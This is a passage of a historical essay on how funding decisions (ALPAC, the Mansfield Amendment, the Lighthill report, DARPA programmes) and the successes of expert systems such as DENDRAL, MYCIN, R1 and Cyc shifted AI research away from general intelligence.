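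ALPAC estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins thinks American spending on translation research was closer to $12–13 million, because the total included a good deal of computer equipment, some linguistics that had little to do with translation, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. He also considers it unfair that ALPAC compared general translation systems, some of them experimental, with a 1954 demonstration that handled only a few carefully chosen sentences. But he agrees that the translations were bad and that the return on the money was poor.

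Substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years, though not all at once. The project at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the one at the University of Texas until 1975, while those at the University of Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before ALPAC reported. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

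ALPAC is an odd example of funders turning against general intelligence, because its target was a practical product. The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics "as science", without expecting useful translations from it, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres. This was almost the opposite of telling researchers to be practical. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that good translation requires general understanding, so cutting translation research arguably meant cutting research on general understanding too. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, also said that a machine would have to "understand" what it translated, but he concluded that the field needed more basic knowledge, and ALPAC agreed with him.

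### The Mansfield Amendment

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, mattered much more to the search for general intelligence. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that ARPA was said to have spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. It gave this money to well-connected groups without competitive review and without asking for any particular result. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, funded it generously, and later returned to run an ARPA-funded project there. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War budget to their own obsessions.

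In late 1969 (Haigh says 1973), Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, which barred the military from funding research without a clear connection to a specific military function. Its supporters worried, during the Vietnam War, that the armed forces had too much influence over universities; they weren't judging AI. Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) kept asking for military justifications and definite results. The NSF was supposed to take over more of the basic research, though it had given few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

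Funding cuts hurt some laboratories. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled DARPA staff saying that they would teach certain researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts to almost nothing. He also blamed the researchers, who had promised too much in their first proposals and felt they couldn't promise less in the next ones.

Peter Hart's career is a clear case of such pressure moving a researcher from a general project to a specialised one. Hart had helped to build the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. When ARPA's money for the robot ran out, he made his name with PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geology, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). We can't tell from his case whether Shakey would have led to further advances if the money had continued.

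### Speech understanding, 1971 to 1976

DARPA's speech-understanding programme is the best example of the new style of funding. In 1971 the agency gave several groups five years to build systems that understood connected speech, and it set the targets in advance. A system had to handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words from several cooperative speakers, misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten, and process speech on a fast computer in no more than a few times the time it took to say.

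Carnegie Mellon University entered two systems. Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs for things such as sounds, words and grammar, which posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard" where the others could use or correct them. Researchers later applied this flexible design to quite different problems. Harpy was simpler and narrower. Its builders combined the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar in advance into one large network, in which every path from beginning to end was a sentence the user was allowed to say. If only "mention" or "discuss" could follow "which papers", for example, Harpy considered no other words at that point. On average, about 33 of the 1,011 words in its vocabulary could come next. The program followed the most promising paths through the network and dropped the rest.

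Harpy met the targets and understood about 95 percent of the test sentences. It did so by ruling out nearly everything people might say, so its success was little help with ordinary conversation. DARPA had hoped for a system that a pilot could talk to, and it declined to fund the five-year programme that researchers proposed next. The final demonstrations took place in 1976, which is hard to reconcile with a popular account that the agency felt cheated and, in 1974, cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year.

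DARPA set a fixed vocabulary, a fixed error rate and a deadline, and these targets favoured the system with the most built-in knowledge of one task. Nobody at DARPA told the researchers to give up general methods, and any funder who set similar targets would probably have got the same result.

### Lighthill's report

British AI research was much smaller. The Science Research Council (SRC) paid for most of it, and the main groups were at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie worked, and at Sussex. Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. In 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. Lighthill's papers include his expenses, which Agar (2020) cites in *What is science for*: he charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days.

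Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with several replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). He divided AI into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced automation | Reading print, planning factory assembly, working out the structure of a molecule | Some respectable results, but fewer than people had hoped |
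| B: Building robots | Hand-eye machines, chess, conversation about toy blocks, general problem solving | Very disappointing |
| C: Computer-based study of the nervous system | Models of vision, memory and parts of the brain | Some respectable results, mainly for psychology |

Lighthill's category B, "building robots", also included chess programs. B stood for "bridge" as well, because he thought this work could be justified mainly by what it contributed to automation and to the study of the brain. He argued that it was contributing too little, so AI had no real unity. He expected AI to split up over the next twenty-five years, with each part joining the field that used it.

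His evidence was often good. Besides the combinatorial explosion, he pointed to chess programs, which still played like experienced amateurs after twenty-five years of effort. Control engineering, with no help from AI, had produced a system that landed large aircraft better than people did. A general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", seemed "as remote as ever". Some scientists had nevertheless written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

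Lighthill also tentatively suggested that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, a theory that has hurt his reputation among AI researchers.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that B should stand for "basic" research. He thought it had its own clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. If he was right, it was a mistake to judge the work only by its usefulness to other people. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh sympathised with this view, while the computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill.

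Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. It would be silly to describe the engineers' subject as "building wind-tunnels". He complained that Lighthill hadn't asked to see the robot when he visited Edinburgh, and hadn't asked leading Americans such as McCarthy and Minsky for their views, although their names appeared in his acknowledgements. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* (1974), objected that the three categories left out the main business of AI, which was to study problem solving independently of its applications and of how animals do it. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

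These objections to Lighthill's categories are fair, but they do less to weaken his evidence, since none of his critics could point to a general-purpose program that worked well. Michie was making his case to people who controlled a budget, and much of his defence was about useful by-products, such as programming languages and search techniques. He proposed judging AI researchers by how far they advanced computer programming, though he still hoped for a general theory of intelligence.

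Agar argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer. He also notes the irony that Michie, in his own report to the council, had drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's, with automation at one end, the brain at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have got his scheme from this report, directly or indirectly. Haigh goes further, saying the council commissioned Lighthill's survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

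The published survey contains no recommendations for specific amounts of funding, and Lighthill removed his comments on particular British projects from it. A panel of computer professionals had also just given the council contrary advice, recommending special encouragement for machine intelligence. So the evidence didn't compel the council's decision, which makes it more plausible that the council already knew what it wanted.

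AI research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex after Lighthill's report, although the most dramatic accounts say the report dismantled British AI. There was no new national effort until the Alvey programme of 1983, a £350 million computing initiative that included AI. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while "Michie moved to the sidelines". He was hardly a neutral judge, but the letter suggests that the dispute was partly about Michie.

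### The money of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would draw logical inferences very quickly and communicate with people in ordinary language. It cost roughly 55 billion yen, or about $400 million. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Haigh calls his campaign hugely successful. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and the European Community with ESPRIT.

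DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, which spent about a billion dollars over ten years. The agency promised Congress direct military benefits and chose three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once hardware got faster.

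Neither programme planned a machine that could do whatever a person can, although their publicity sometimes suggested that they sought general intelligence. Both aimed to produce components that would be useful for many tasks. Japan's planners wanted a new type of computer for the country's industry to sell, and DARPA wanted technology for the armed forces.

The consortium that American industry formed to meet the Japanese challenge did fund one much more general project, Cyc. Douglas Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years. Haigh credits Cyc with 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these figures probably describe the whole consortium, since 400 people would have finished Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years. Even so, the boom in applied AI paid for the period's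 most ambitious attempt to give a machine common sense.

In 1984, at the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference what might go wrong: the vehicles wouldn't drive, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, the start-ups would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a war.

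The market for specialized computers for running LISP, the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987 as ordinary workstations caught up, and companies found expert systems costly to maintain. At the end of that year DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle, and it moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical machines. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with working parallel computers that hardly anyone wanted to buy. Some DARPA-funded work did succeed. Its speech research went well, and vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon laid a foundation for later self-driving cars. A planning program from the battle-management work reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had ever spent on AI.

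The researchers who lost their funding this time were mostly working on applications. Being practical had not protected them.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Popular histories usually describe two AI winters, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 into the 1990s. Nearly everyone accepts the second. But Nils Nilsson, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute and later wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 a boom, and those years include most of the supposed first winter.

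Haigh tested the idea with membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was becoming a larger part of computer science. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books through the 1970s. An international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly a thousand people, compared with about ten at Dartmouth.

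These figures are good evidence against a general collapse. They are weaker evidence about money, because a person can join a society without having a grant, and weaker still about goals. Haigh allows that the few famous laboratories may have suffered while the rest of the field grew. That exception matters because the most ambitious work on general intelligence was concentrated in those laboratories. Their members also gave the lectures and wrote the memoirs, which may be why the decade is remembered as a bad one for AI as a whole.

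The field's membership nearly tripled in five years while it turned towards specialised knowledge. This rules out one version of the common story, that researchers dropped the general goal because AI was dying.

### What came first?

The change of goal often came before the funding cuts, which suggests that the cuts did not cause it. Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from detailed chemical knowledge, in 1965. This was four years before the Mansfield Amendment, when ARPA was giving Stanford money with few conditions. Newell dated the move to small artificial problems to about 1965 as well.

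Lighthill's survey is evidence that researchers were changing their approach before it could have caused any cuts. In July 1972, Lighthill wrote that experience had "increasingly forced" researchers in automation to rely on detailed knowledge of each problem rather than on general techniques, and that this conclusion was "rapidly gaining acceptance". He used the researchers' change of mind to argue for changing what the council paid for.

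Nobody can tell from dates alone whether the people who changed goals later did so for funding or because they doubted general methods. Expert systems spread during the 1970s, after DARPA had begun to ask for military uses, and Hart was probably not the only person who chose work that would be funded. But a researcher who already doubted general methods would also have found it easy to do what the sponsor wanted.

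Britain had Lighthill's report and the United States had no equivalent, yet Americans took up specialised systems at least as eagerly. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, so a lack of money can't explain the shift. But DARPA was applying pressure of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Lighthill's report. After ALPAC, machine translation continued to progress in Europe and Japan, where research funding hadn't collapsed, and Hutchins thinks the United States damaged itself by dropping out. Funding clearly affected who worked on translation. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during the American winter. Neither case shows that researchers with steady money kept general intelligence as their main goal. Such a case may exist, but most histories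 of AI in English cover only the United States and Britain.

Money probably had a stronger effect on what people were willing to say. McDermott predicted in 1984 that after a crash everybody would hurriedly rename their projects. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s, and neural network researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. But funding wasn't the only reason. Haigh points out that before the money ran out, the leading laboratories and textbooks had already defined AI as the manipulation of symbols, which excluded neural networks.

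## Why did researchers turn to specialised systems?

Researchers also had their own reasons for turning to specialised systems. Programs with a lot of knowledge about one subject did work that otherwise required a trained expert, which no general problem solver had managed. From the 1980s, shared tests made it easy to show progress on a single task, but there was no comparable way to show that a program had become more generally intelligent. Many researchers also began to describe their field in terms that didn't require a general machine, though this didn't always mean they had rejected the original goal.

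### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

In the mid-1960s Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL at Stanford. The program worked out the structure of organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards a sample with high-energy electrons and records the masses of the fragments. The same atoms can often be arranged in hundreds of ways, so DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge to avoid considering most of these arrangements.

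One of DENDRAL's rules was about ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom with an oxygen atom attached sits between two carbon chains. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 units. A ketone tends to break on one side of this pair or the other, so the two large fragments this produces both contain the pair, and their masses add up to the molecule's mass plus 28. For example, a ketone with chains of 43 and 57 units weighs 128. Its two large fragments weigh 71 and 85, which add up to 156, or 128 plus 28. When DENDRAL found such a pattern, it classified the molecule as a ketone and excluded all other structures. The rule is useless outside chemistry, but it could eliminate many candidates at once.

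Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, attributed DENDRAL's power largely to the "vast amount of chemical knowledge" that controlled its search. Feigenbaum generalised this as "knowledge is power", which first appeared in print in *On Generality of Problem Solving* (1971). Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, later called it the knowledge principle, which holds that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well.

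The knowledge principle implies that a general program would need a great deal of knowledge about every subject, and that somebody would have to supply it. It doesn't imply that general intelligence is impossible or undesirable, and DENDRAL's makers had not lost interest in generality. An earlier version of the 1971 paper, *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1970), discussed the poor performance that comes with too much generality, but also a "symbiotic relationship" between generality and expertness. It ended with a design for a general problem solver based on the "big switch" theory, in which a general program would be, roughly, a collection of experts with a switch to select the right one. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues write in *DENDRAL* (1993) that the project also sought generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. If a program could learn chemistry from data,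 perhaps the same method would work for other subjects.

### A MYCIN rule at work

In the early 1970s some of the same people, together with the medical student Edward Shortliffe and several doctors, built MYCIN, which advised on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the two main parts of such an expert system: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them. MYCIN's knowledge base grew to about 500 rules. If-then rules are an old way to store expertise, and Babylonian scribes had catalogued thousands of them by about 650 BC.

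Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 36 as a typical example. Suppose that an organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't keep a certain violet stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen). Then there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the group called *Bacteroides*. The number is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. MYCIN would use the rule as follows:

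1. MYCIN has to identify an organism from a patient's blood, so it retrieves all the rules that draw conclusions about identity, including Rule 36.
2. The doctor has already entered the stain and the shape, which both satisfy the rule.
3. MYCIN doesn't know whether the organism is anaerobic. It makes this a subgoal and looks for other rules that could settle the matter. If they fail, it asks the doctor.
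4. If the doctor doesn't know either, MYCIN ignores Rule 36. But suppose the doctor answers that the organism is anaerobic, with a certainty of 0.8.
5. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the three conditions, 0.8, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule. The result is 0.48.
6. Suppose another rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN then removes half of the remaining doubt, so the total rises from 0.48 to 0.74.

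Working backwards from a goal in this way keeps the questions relevant, and it let MYCIN explain why it asked them. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. When the doctor typed "WHY", MYCIN replied that the answer would help show whether the organism had got into the sample by accident. After a second "WHY", it replied that this would help establish whether the organism was causing significant disease. After a third, it replied that this in turn determined which organisms needed treatment.

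MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge. The Stanford group later removed the medical rules and offered the rest, under the name EMYCIN, as a tool for building expert systems on other subjects. MYCIN's method was therefore about as general as the methods of the 1950s, and like them it was weak without knowledge. Nearly all of the program's skill was in its rules, and rules for meningitis did not help with other problems.

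### MYCIN against the specialists

In two early evaluations, experts approved about 75 percent of MYCIN's advice. This result was hard to interpret because the experts knew the advice came from a program, and nobody knew how much of a human specialist's advice they would have approved. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a better test. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis and wrote a detailed summary of each. For every case, MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed drugs from the summary, before anyone had identified the cause. The tenth prescription was the treatment the patient had received at a county hospital.

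Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, in random order and a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
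|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty. With ten cases, this is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it was better. Specialists also disagreed so much that evaluators accepted fewer than half of the prescriptions from one of the five Stanford faculty members. Yu and colleagues credit much of MYCIN's success to thoroughness, since it never failed to check for a rare disease. In five of the seven instances where a human prescriber missed a treatable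 cause, the patient had tuberculous meningitis.

The test left out a doctor's work of examining patients and deciding what to put in the summaries. Somebody had already done this, so MYCIN started from what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation. It could then give expert advice, but it couldn't have taken account of anything that its questions didn't cover. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine practice, and Yu and colleagues said that cost, legal responsibility and acceptance by physicians remained open questions.

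### R1 and the price of expertise

R1, later called XCON, showed that an expert system could pay for itself. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers to order. A customer's order might leave out a cable or a power supply, or include parts that didn't fit in the same cabinet. R1 added the missing parts and worked out where everything should go. The company began using R1 in 1980, and by 1986 the system was saving it an estimated $40 million a year.

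R1 did very little search because its rules usually determined the correct next step. This worked only while the rules matched the company's products. By 1987 R1 had about 6,200 rules, and people had to change roughly half of them every year.

Other companies followed. By 1994 industry was using "a few thousand" expert systems, according to a research agenda edited by Grosz and Davis (1994) for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The General Problem Solver, by comparison, had solved simple puzzles. Researchers could see that specialised systems were producing better results without thinking general intelligence impossible.

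### Brittleness and Cyc

In 1984 McCarthy pointed out a gap in the medical program MYCIN's knowledge. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss first. A human doctor would treat the fluid loss, so the program could still be useful, but only to someone who knew what it left out. Douglas Lenat gave the example of a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles when asked about a rusty old car.

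Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named this kind of brittleness and the amount of labour required as two major limitations of large programs. Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis proposed that, to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects. For example, a program that knew nothing about cholera could still use the fact that people die if they lose too much water. On this hypothesis, pursuing general intelligence would help to correct the faults of specialised systems.

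Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to provide the missing breadth. His team would write down the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats one of Lenat's examples: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was greatly saddened." The reader has to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to make such inferences, it was supposed to learn more by reading, and later by running its own experiments.

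The team wrote its facts and rules in a logical language. One rule was that if event A causes event B, then A comes before B. To limit the search, they divided the knowledge into thousands of "micro-theories", each about one area, such as European geography. Each micro-theory had to be internally consistent but could contradict others. The team also added more than 1,000 modules for particular kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about time. Even the most ambitious general project of the period therefore used specialised methods to make its reasoning fast enough.

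Lenat at first thought that Cyc would need a couple of million general assertions. By about 2009 it had more than five million, but he had raised his estimate to 200 million. At the average rate of Cyc's first 25 years, the rest would have taken nearly another thousand years. He hoped to speed this up by getting Cyc to collect statements from the web and asking people to check them in an online game. When Nilsson played, one question was whether all spaghetti marinara includes some garlic. He and most other players said yes, and Cyc added the statement to its knowledge base.

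Cyc had some practical uses. Medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to query patient databases. But Nilsson reports that it failed on some problems people find easy, that its size made some of its reasoning impractically slow, and that it still couldn't translate typical English questions into its own language without the user's help. Outsiders also found it hard to evaluate because most of the work was private. In lecture notes, McCarthy (2004) asked whether more Cyc axioms of the same kind would lead to human-level AI, and answered "No". When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of assertions but still could not learn the rest by reading.

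Cyc's failure shows that a dedicated team couldn't write enough common-sense knowledge by hand, at least in this form, but not that such knowledge is unnecessary. The practical lesson was still discouraging for researchers in the 1990s, because specialised systems were brittle without broad knowledge and the largest attempt to supply it had not made them robust.

### Progress that anyone could check

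AI researchers had often supported their claims with demonstrations, which could mislead an audience about what a program could do on other examples. Cohen and Howe complained in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (1988) that the field was "wasting opportunities to understand" the expensive systems it built, and called for systematic evaluation at each stage of research.

A better way of testing systems was already spreading in speech recognition. DARPA's 1970s programme had set numerical targets in advance. In the mid-1980s, the agency began giving every research group the same training recordings, and a government standards laboratory then tested the systems on unseen recordings. This arrangement, called a shared task, requires common data, a scoring rule and test items that nobody can prepare for individually.

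Researchers usually score speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "show me the fastest ship" and the system prints "show the fastest ships", it has left out one word and got another wrong, so the error rate is two out of five, or 40 percent. The measure counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally, but it leaves little room for argument, and even a funder who knows nothing about acoustics can see that 10 percent is better than 15.

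One early shared task used questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sphinx, a system by Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, recognised 96 percent of the words when a grammar left the equivalent of about 20 choices for the next word. Accuracy fell to 94 percent with about 60 choices, and to 71 percent with no grammar, when any of 997 words could come next. Unlike many earlier systems, Sphinx didn't have to be retrained for each new speaker. But much of its accuracy still depended on restricting what people could say, as Harpy's had in 1976.

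Researchers at IBM applied the statistical methods of speech recognition to translation. Their material was the record of the Canadian parliament, which exists in both English and French. For a given French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

where P(*e*) is how probable *e* is as a piece of English, and P(*f* | *e*) is how probable it is that a translator would turn *e* into *f*. The program estimated both from the texts, without any hand-written grammar or dictionary of meanings.

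ALPAC's Russian example, in which *luk* means either "onion" or "bow" and follows the words "wheat, peas", illustrates the method. Suppose translators render "onion" as *luk* 90 percent of the time and "bow" as *luk* 40 percent of the time, because Russian has other words for other kinds of bow. Suppose also that after "wheat, peas" the next English word is "onion" once in 500 cases and "bow" once in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives "onion" a score of 0.9 × 0.002, or 0.0018, and "bow" a score of 0.4 × 0.000001, or 0.0000004. The program picks "onion" because its score is 4,500 times as high. A person would pick it because onions are vegetables, but the program only has to count which words occur together.

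In a small early test that IBM's researchers published in 1990, the program produced acceptable translations of about half of 73 French sentences. In DARPA's 1993 comparison, its successor Candide wrote more fluent English than Systran, a long-established system with hand-written rules, but preserved less of the meaning. The shared test measured these differences precisely. It also gave researchers a practical reason to set aside the belief that a translation program must first understand the text, because they could improve the score without settling that question.

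### What a contest rewards

Suppose one general program scores 70 percent on each of ten shared tasks, while ten specialised programs each score 80 percent on a different task and zero on the rest. If each task has its own contest, the general program loses all ten, although it is the only entrant that can do more than one task. A laboratory gets no credit for breadth, so to win or publish it has to beat the best specialised program on a particular task.

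Specialised programs usually have an advantage in such a contest because their builders can leave out everything the test doesn't include. A speech recogniser for questions about ships doesn't need the word "onion" in its vocabulary. If everyone in the recordings speaks clearly into a good microphone, the builders can rely on that too. These are sensible engineering choices, but they make the score a poor guide to how the system would perform elsewhere. Testing on items the builders haven't seen doesn't solve this problem, because those items come from the same narrow source.

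A contest in breadth, with a single program attempting many different tasks, would require somebody to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them, and Legg and Hutter's formula shows how much depends on such choices. The programs of the 1980s would also have scored close to zero. When scores are that low, researchers cannot tell whether their latest change was an improvement, which is the same problem Minsky had found with hill-climbing.

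Shared tasks, however, favoured methods that researchers could reuse on other tasks. The IBM translation group, for example, took its mathematics from speech recognition. A method that learns from examples needs new examples for a new task, not new hand-written rules. Shared tasks therefore encouraged narrow systems built with increasingly general methods, which mattered when researchers later returned to the goal of general intelligence.

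### Brooks and the insects

Some researchers, the best known being Rodney Brooks of MIT, objected to dividing intelligence into tasks but didn't want to return to general reasoners either. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks observed that no one talked any more about replicating "the full gamut of human intelligence", and that researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems such as vision, language and the representation of knowledge. He thought human intelligence was still too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to divide it into the right parts.

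Brooks argued partly from the timing of evolution. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive. I. J. Good's argument about the lizard had relied on the same kind of timetable, but how long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer.

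Brooks also repeated the old criticism that people did the hard part of the work for conventional programs by reducing the world to a short list of symbols. Real robots have to do that part themselves. He proposed building complete but simple robots, testing them in the real world and adding abilities in layers. The bottom layer might keep the robot from hitting things, a second might make it wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. Each layer would connect sensing directly to action, with no central model of the world for planning.

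One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks at MIT. No part of it held a plan for doing so. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to search for a can, and when something interrupted a beam of light between the fingers, the hand closed. This worked in busy offices, where somebody could easily move a can after a robot had made a detailed plan to collect it.

Herbert was a specialised system by any ordinary standard, but Brooks built it because he expected general intelligence to grow out of such creatures. Nilsson quotes a later list of the abilities Brooks wanted machines to have as a foundation for general intelligence: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. The difficulty was in getting from insect-like behaviour to a child's abilities. Nobody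 showed that adding more layers could eventually enable such a robot to hold a conversation.

### A definition that fits any task

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. They organised the subject around the rational agent, which takes the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. Their examples included a medical diagnosis system, an oil refinery controller and an automated taxi driver.

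This textbook definition doesn't mention people, and it leaves the environment and the performance measure open. A program that controls a refinery perfectly is fully rational, even if it can do nothing else. A human-level machine would also be fully rational if it made the best use of what it knew. Legg and Hutter later built their measure of general intelligence from similar parts, but they added up an agent's success over all environments. The textbook definition applies to one environment at a time, so a researcher could spend a whole career on work that properly counted as AI without working on generality.

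The definition also suited a field that was becoming more mathematical. In *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* (1996), Doyle, Dean and colleagues listed modelling rationality, mainly in the sense used in economics and decision theory, among the broad directions of research. They reported a "sea-change" in methods since about 1980, after which rigorous science, engineering and mathematics overshadowed other work in much of the literature. They also acknowledged that taking on badly defined problems had earned AI some disrespect. Researchers can prove a theorem or run a controlled experiment only on a problem that has been stated exactly, and in the 1990s problems in scheduling or speech were much easier to state exactly than the problem of general intelligence.

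Concern for their reputations also led researchers towards specialised systems. Nilsson recalls that during the AI winter they made fewer brave predictions and concentrated on what they could achieve at the time. They wanted to help people rather than replace them, and became satisfied with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to larger systems such as databases and word processors. He describes this as a move from "strong" to "weak" AI, using both terms loosely to refer to abilities rather than minds. When he proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask what exactly the robot was going to do, and the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied them.

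*Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) had described the same shift as one from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", whose competence was highly specialised. McCarthy dated the shift to before the AI winter. He wrote that all the early workers had taken human-level AI as the goal, and that "AI as an industrial technology with limited goals came along in the 1970s." The two dates are compatible, because expert systems spread in the 1970s while many people still made bold claims about where they would lead. Those claims became scarce in the late 1980s.

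### Rejected, postponed or divided?

When people say that AI researchers "abandoned" human-level AI, they may mean that researchers decided it was the wrong goal, postponed it until they had better ideas, or split it into parts to be combined later. Researchers who think the goal is wrong have no reason to return to it when methods improve, while those who postponed it do. Those who split it up should at some point work on combining the parts.

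There is some evidence that some researchers rejected the goal outright. Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy on the frame problem, and Kenneth Ford argued that human-level AI was not a sensible aim. They said that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that programs already did better than people in many areas, so human performance could be too modest a target. They added that "there is no shortage of humans". Nilsson replied that human labour is expensive, so there will always be an incentive to automate it, and that scientists will want working models of the mind in any case. The comparison with birds is a good argument against copying how people think, but a weaker one against building a machine with the same range of abilities, since such a machine could work differently inside.

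Hayes and Ford were probably in a minority. Nilsson, writing in about 2009, reports that many researchers still aimed for human-level AI. McCarthy never gave up the goal, and in 2004 he thought reaching it might take five years or five hundred. Researchers who aimed at short-term results had at best postponed it. McCarthy doubted that much of their work was on any path to human-level AI, and remarked that "the researchers don't claim it".

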